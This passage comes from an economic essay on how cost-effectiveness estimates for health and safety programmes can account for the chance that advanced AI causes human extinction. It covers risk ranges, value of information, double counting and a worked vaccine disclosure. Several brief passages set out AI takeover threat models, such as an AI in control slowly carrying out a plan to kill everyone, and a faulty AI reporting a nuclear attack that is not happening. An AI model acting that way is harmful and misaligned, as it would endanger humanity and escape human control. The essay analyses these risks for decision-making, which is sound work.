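At $10 million a life, removing a tenth of that risk is worth $10,000 to each American, or $3.4 trillion for the whole country. A programme that achieved this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still be a bargain.

This case holds even if the AI term is zero. Without AI, the same calculation gives each American a risk of about 0.45% per decade, so removing a tenth of it would still be worth about $1.5 trillion. That money would go to preventing pandemics and nuclear war, so the argument specifically for AI safety still depends on an AI term.

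That term could be too large or too small. Ord's 10% includes catastrophes that people survive, so treating all of it as mass death overstates the danger. But a constant rate may understate the danger in the next few years. Shulman and Thornley explain that Ord multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The LEAP experts' answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Multiplying that by Ord's 20% chance of catastrophe gives a 4% risk by 2039, compared with about 1.4% at a constant rate.

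### Which results depend on the assumptions

None of the four models combines an arrival distribution with q. They are explicit about the chance of extinction but simplify its timing:

| Model | When AI arrives | Chance of extinction | Benefits if all goes well | Future generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Danger strikes after 5 to 20 years, if at all | 0 to 2%, lower with spending | Mostly left out | Left out of the baseline |
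| *The Economics of p(doom)* | AI has just taken over | The planner's highest acceptable risk | Growth of 5% to 40% a year | Included, with discounting |
| Bostrom | When the decision-maker chooses, in the basic version | 1% to 99%, lower with time | Life expectancy of 1,400 years | Left out |
| Shulman and Thornley | No date, constant risk | Ord's 10% a century, for existential catastrophe | Left out | Not needed |

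An arrival distribution would change the answers most where spending takes time to have an effect. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* compares the best schedule for safety funding with a constant rate of spending. If safety is moderately difficult, the best schedule does 39% better when the median arrival date is 2030, but only 12% better when it is 2050.

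The case for some extra safety spending holds across nearly all the published risk estimates, because so many lives are at stake that even a tiny reduction in risk is valuable. It fails only if the extra work achieves almost nothing or does harm. Widening the range for the chance of extinction doesn't test either possibility, so models also need a range for how effective the work is, including negative values.

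The larger claims are less secure. Jones's figure of 8% of GDP depends on his range for the initial risk and on how he counts the years of sacrifice. Whether a 1% chance of extinction is acceptable depends on how much people would gain from more consumption or longer lives, and better forecasts of AI wouldn't settle that question. An estimate of how quickly safety research lowers the risk would help most in deciding how long to delay AI. At a 50% initial risk, raising that rate from 1% to 10% a year changes Bostrom's answer from no delay to more than nine years.

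## Is a wide range better than no AI term at all?

A wide range is usually better than no AI term, because leaving AI out sets its extinction risk to zero. But a range improves an estimate only if readers can see where it came from and how it changes the result. Critics have good objections to a single averaged figure, and some prefer methods that need no precise probability.

### What a missing term assumes

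Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, gave a lecture on extinction in May 2026, published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He writes the value of the future as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c) × S dt

Here u(c) is the wellbeing people get from consumption at time t, ρ is the discount rate, and E is the average over possible futures. S is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction, so its average is the chance of survival calculated earlier. Leaving AI out of that calculation sets the extinction risk from AI to zero, as before.

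This is true of any omitted danger, so it doesn't prove that AI belongs in the model. Nobody can list every possible catastrophe, and leaving out asteroids makes almost no difference. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of how researchers study existential risk, suggests a plausibility threshold to keep attention away from highly improbable or fictional events. A consistent analyst would apply the same threshold to every danger. AI passes CEARCH's threshold, since even the superforecasters' estimate for AI is larger than CEARCH's whole later discount for extinction.

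Leigh accepts that extinction involves "Knightian" uncertainty, meaning that nobody can calculate the odds. Insurers can draw on records showing that about 1 house in 300 catches fire each year, but no such record exists for human extinction. He still thinks economists would lose a disciplined way to weigh the loss if they abandoned cost-benefit analysis. He mentions estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe from zero to above 20%, declines to choose one, and argues that even modest probabilities justify more spending on safety.

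### What happens after arrival

The case for an explicit AI term is stronger if the model already uses an arrival date. An analyst who stops counting a programme's benefits in 2035 because AI may have arrived might be assuming that by 2036 everyone is dead, that the disease has a cure, or that nobody can tell what effect the programme still has.

Clancy meets this demand by explaining why the years after arrival should cancel out, without estimating q. By this argument, every such model needs a statement about life after arrival, but only some need a probability of extinction.

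The statement should also cover timing. In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would not be easy for AI. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in control would not need to hurry, since it might have billions of years to carry out its plan. If that is right, the long-run chance of extinction could be high even if the chance within a 30-year programme is low. The 30-year figure is the one needed to assess a vaccine, though someone who values the distant future needs the long-run figure.

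### Letting readers use their own number

Because the expected total falls linearly as q rises, a reader needs only two figures to replace the analyst's q with another. Suppose a programme prevents 3,000 DALYs, 750 of them expected after AI arrives. A reader who puts q at 2% subtracts 15 from the total, and one who puts it at 40% subtracts 300. Neither could make this adjustment if the evaluator published only a final average. Cremer and Kemp point out that readers can more easily reject or correct for a researcher's values when these are explicit, and the same is true of a researcher's guesses about AI.

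A range can also show that a dispute doesn't affect a decision. In the earlier comparison of salt policy with GiveWell's top charities, if AI arrives after ten years, q would have to exceed 69% to lower the ratio from 30 to below 10. A funder who requires a ratio of 10 can approve the campaign without settling the argument about extinction.

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies a standard tool, the expected value of perfect information, to global catastrophic risks (GCR). It measures how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker knew the disputed number first. For the salt campaign, this value is zero unless the funder thinks q might be above 69%.

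It is larger for the earlier choice between AI safety and pandemic work, where $1 billion removes either 1% of AI risk or 0.01 percentage points of pandemic risk. Suppose a funder thinks the chance of extinction from AI is equally likely to be 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, or 3%, the AI experts':

1. AI safety lowers the chance of extinction by 0.0038 points in the first case and 0.03 in the second, or 0.0169 on average. The pandemic project manages about 0.01 in both, so the funder should choose AI safety.
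2. A funder who knew the answer would switch to the pandemic project in the first case, which raises the average to 0.02 points.
3. Knowing the answer therefore makes the money about 18% more effective. The funder could spend up to 15% of the budget on finding out and still come out ahead.

This result depends on the inputs held fixed. If $1 billion removed only 0.1% of AI risk, the pandemic project would be the better choice in both cases, and knowing the risk from AI would not change the decision. A funder in that position should study how much safety work reduces the risk.

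### Whose opinion is the range?

A range for q might contain little more than what its author believed before looking at any evidence. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked the philosopher about a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Researchers studied asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change closely and found that none was likely to kill everyone. People who worried about extinction then became more confident in the dangers that are hardest to study, such as future AI.

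Thorstad thinks they should have become less worried overall. If we knew that extinction was likely this century, ruling out the familiar causes would be good evidence that AI would be the cause. Since we don't know that, each danger that turns out to be small is a reason to lower our estimate of the total risk. He also thinks the forecasts vary as widely as we would expect if they contained a lot of noise and very little information. Good forecasters have proved themselves on questions about the next year or two, which is weak evidence that they can predict human extinction.

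But an estimate of zero is also an opinion, and Thorstad doesn't hold it. Pierson and Gibert recalled that, when pressed for a number, he gave one a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6, or roughly 1 in 600. An analyst can use a figure like that as the low end of the range.

His evidence also fits some dangers better than others. He notes that many species survive for millions of years, and that the only mammal he can name that died out from a pandemic is a rat on a single island. This is reassuring about disease, but no other species has built a technology that might outthink it. Asteroid research is reassuring because astronomers would probably have found a large one on its way here, but nobody can yet search for dangerous AI systems of the 2040s in the same way.

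Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reason to lower the range, but not to remove it. The analyst must still choose whose estimates to use and how to weight them. Cremer and Kemp complain that a small, unrepresentative group makes most of these judgements, and they want a wider public to help decide which risks are acceptable. An evaluator can't consult the public on every grant, but it can take the two ends of its range from people who disagree, and name those people.

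### When a few high answers dominate

If the true risk is tiny, an estimate can be far too high but only slightly too low, so Thorstad concludes that averaging scattered estimates will push the result up. The effect is large even with a moderate range. If q has a lognormal distribution with a 90% range from 0.1% to 20%, the highest 5% of values account for about 45% of the mean.

Cremer and Kemp describe an extreme version of this problem, known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the prize is so large that, on a strict calculation, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Cremer and Kemp see the same logic in Bostrom's argument that the future might contain 10^54 people, so even a minute reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion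 lives.

Pascal's mugging works only because the possible payoff has no upper limit. An analyst who uses q to discount a health programme can remove at most the benefits that come after AI arrives. Giving 1% probability to the view that AI is certain to kill everyone lowers the estimate by at most 1%. The objection is therefore weak against an AI term in an ordinary cost-effectiveness estimate, but much stronger against a calculation that credits AI safety with trillions of future lives. An analyst making that kind of calculation should at least show a separate result for the next few generations, as Duffy did.

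### AI could make other dangers smaller or larger

A term that includes only the extinction risk from AI may even have the wrong sign. If AI arrived now and immediately ended all the other dangers in Ord's estimates, which carry a combined risk of 7.4%, it would improve humanity's chance of surviving the century whenever q was below 7.4%. Many published estimates of q are below that level.

In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use the term "net risk" for the risk that remains after allowing for a technology's benefits. They think AI could help people detect pandemics and asteroids, but they expect it to worsen other dangers. For example, a faulty AI system might report a nuclear attack that isn't happening, or a government might start a war because it trusts AI to find and destroy all the enemy's missiles.

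Uncertainty about whether AI would help or harm survival is a reason to let the range include negative values. Leaving AI out assumes that its good and bad effects on survival cancel exactly, which is very unlikely. For most programmes the correction is small. If AI ended all of Ord's other dangers when it arrived, the chance of survival over the next twenty years would rise by about 1.5%, and if it doubled them, the chance would fall by about the same amount. Over centuries, however, the correction could be larger than q.

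### Counting the same danger twice

GiveWell's 1.4% a year for unforeseen events may already include some allowance for AI, and Clancy's 2% certainly does. Adding a separate AI term to either would count part of the risk twice. RAND's description of AI implies another overlap, because a forecast of nuclear war may include wars that AI helps to start. Adding that forecast to one for AI catastrophe would count those wars twice.

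An analyst can avoid double counting by dividing the general rate into parts, or by stating that it already covers AI and adding nothing. Forgetting to do this usually causes only a small error. Over 30 years of equal benefits, an allowance of 1.4% a year removes 5.7 of the 30 units, while an AI term with q at 5% and the LEAP experts' dates removes less than 0.4. The error becomes serious when someone adds the full chance of AI's arrival to a rate that already covers AI, because that chance is many times larger than the chance of extinction.

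### Figures that people trust too much

Cremer and Kemp argue that numbers make personal intuitions look objective, and that most readers take them as a sign of scientific credibility. They also complain that journalists keep reporting Ord's 1 in 6 for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. Leigh made the same mistake in his lecture when he defined extinction as the loss of the whole species and then gave Ord's 1 in 6 as the odds of it. One of Thorstad's interviewers also made it. If an economist and a philosopher can confuse existential catastrophe with extinction, a donor who skims a charity's website probably will too.

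However, an estimate without an AI term is also a precise number. A donor who reads "$50 per DALY" may trust it just as much, without knowing that it assumes no risk from AI. An evaluator can make misquotation less likely by emphasizing how the AI term changes the result. "Allowing for extinction by AI raises the cost from $50 to between $50 and $59" is harder to turn into a headline about doom than "a 20% chance of extinction".

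### Alternatives to a single distribution

Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that precise probabilities become less suitable as uncertainty grows. He said the people governments and oil companies pay to think 50 or 100 years ahead mostly use other methods.

One alternative is to report a separate result for each scenario. For the 30-year programme described earlier, the total is 30 units if AI never arrives or if it arrives and changes nothing. The total is 10 if AI arrives after year 10 and either cures the disease or kills everyone. A donor who would pay for 10 units can fund the programme without estimating any probabilities. A donor who needs 20 has to decide which scenarios are more likely, which means estimating probabilities informally.

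Break-even values need less from the analyst, who only has to calculate how high q must be to change the decision, as with the 69% for salt policy. Break-even values work best for a yes-or-no choice with one disputed input. If v, the value of a year of benefits after arrival, is also in dispute, the break-even q changes with v. Info-gap decision theory, which Thorstad mentions, extends the idea by calculating how wrong all the estimates could be before a choice gives an unacceptable result.

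Philosophers also use imprecise probabilities, which replace a single distribution with a set of distributions or an interval. An option is clearly better if it wins under every member of the set. In the choice between AI safety and pandemic work, an interval from 0.38% to 3% gives no clear winner, so the funder needs another rule. One is to choose the option with the best worst case. This favours the pandemic project, which always removes nearly 0.01 points of risk, while AI safety might remove only 0.0038. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between the chosen option and the one that would have been best. This favours AI safety, because wrongly choosing the pandemic project could forgo 0.02 points of risk reduction, while wrongly choosing AI safety could forgo only 0.006. The interval represents the funder's knowledge more accurately, but the decision now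 depends on which rule the funder chooses.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

An official US government assessment describes the risk from AI in words instead of giving a probability. In 2022 Congress required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats to civilisation over the next 30 years, and they commissioned RAND to do it. Congress asked for likelihood estimates where these were feasible and credible.

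Willis and colleagues give the most precise figures for natural dangers. They expect a supervolcanic eruption about once in 15,000 years and an asteroid impact large enough to devastate the planet about once in 10 million years. They report published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that range from "negligible" to more than 80%. They call the likelihood of AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and give no estimate of their own, although they quote surveys of researchers with medians from 2% to 5%.

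They chose not to build the study around probabilities for two main reasons. Evidence about new dangers is too thin, and they doubted that even a structured survey of experts could make up for the lack. The six dangers also come from such different processes that comparing them by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they asked the same questions about each danger, including how it could cause harm, how good the evidence is and how people could prevent it.

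This suits a government that is planning precautions, because officials can require human control over nuclear weapons without knowing q. It is less useful to someone calculating a cost per DALY, who needs a number rather than "deeply uncertain". The study also doesn't justify leaving AI out. RAND gave no single probability for nuclear war either, and that is no reason to assume nuclear war can't happen. Willis and colleagues warn against mistaking low confidence in an estimate for low probability.

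Even without numbers, they had to make difficult judgements. They found no compelling evidence that AI could take over within 30 years, and called the likelihood over a century unknowable. A summary table lists the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, but according to the text beside it, any change is hard to determine with confidence. A numerical range could have shown readers how far those statements disagree.

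The study is also two years old, which is a long time in AI. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* introduces a September 2026 strategy paper by noting that a growing number of experts believe superintelligence is possible. Structured surveys have also become more common. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, another RAND study, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 experts to find policies that would make an AI catastrophe less likely. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts how severe various AI risks could become. Neither survey removes the original doubt, because experts can rank policies or dangers without good evidence about q.

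### An example disclosure

An evaluator can combine several of these methods in a short note. Suppose a vaccine programme costs $150,000 and prevents 100 DALYs a year for 30 years from 2027, and the funder will pay up to $100 per DALY. The programme is invented, but the arrival forecasts are the ones used earlier. The note might read:

> Without an AI term, the programme costs $50 per DALY.
>
> The main arrival dates come from the LEAP experts' answers about AGI, which imply a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On these dates, 25% of the benefits come after arrival. On the dates from the Metaculus forecast for general AI, whose criteria are easier to meet, 78% do.
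>
> The chance that AI's arrival causes human extinction, q, has a 90% range from 0.1% to 20%, with a median of 1.4% and a mean of 4.8%. The range is a judgement. The low end is a tenth of the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The high end is Ord's estimate for any existential catastrophe after human-level AI, including those that people survive. Extinction, if it happens, follows arrival at once, and q is the same for early and late arrival.
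>
> In the main result, survivors benefit from the vaccine as much after arrival as before. Two further results halve or ignore the benefits after arrival. The estimate includes no other discount, so it does not count AI twice, and it assumes that AI leaves other dangers unchanged.
>
> | Assumption | Cost per DALY, LEAP dates | Cost per DALY, Metaculus dates |
> |---|---|---|
> | No AI term | $50 | $50 |
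> | q = 0.1% | $50 | $50 |
> | q = 4.8% (mean) | $51 | $52 |
> | q = 20% | $53 | $59 |
> | q = 4.8%, later benefits halved | $58 | $85 |
> | No benefits counted after arrival | $67 | $227 |
>
> On the LEAP dates, the programme stays below $100 per DALY whatever q is. On the Metaculus dates, it goes above $100 if q is more than 64%, or if q is 4.8% and the vaccine does less than 38% as much good after arrival as before.
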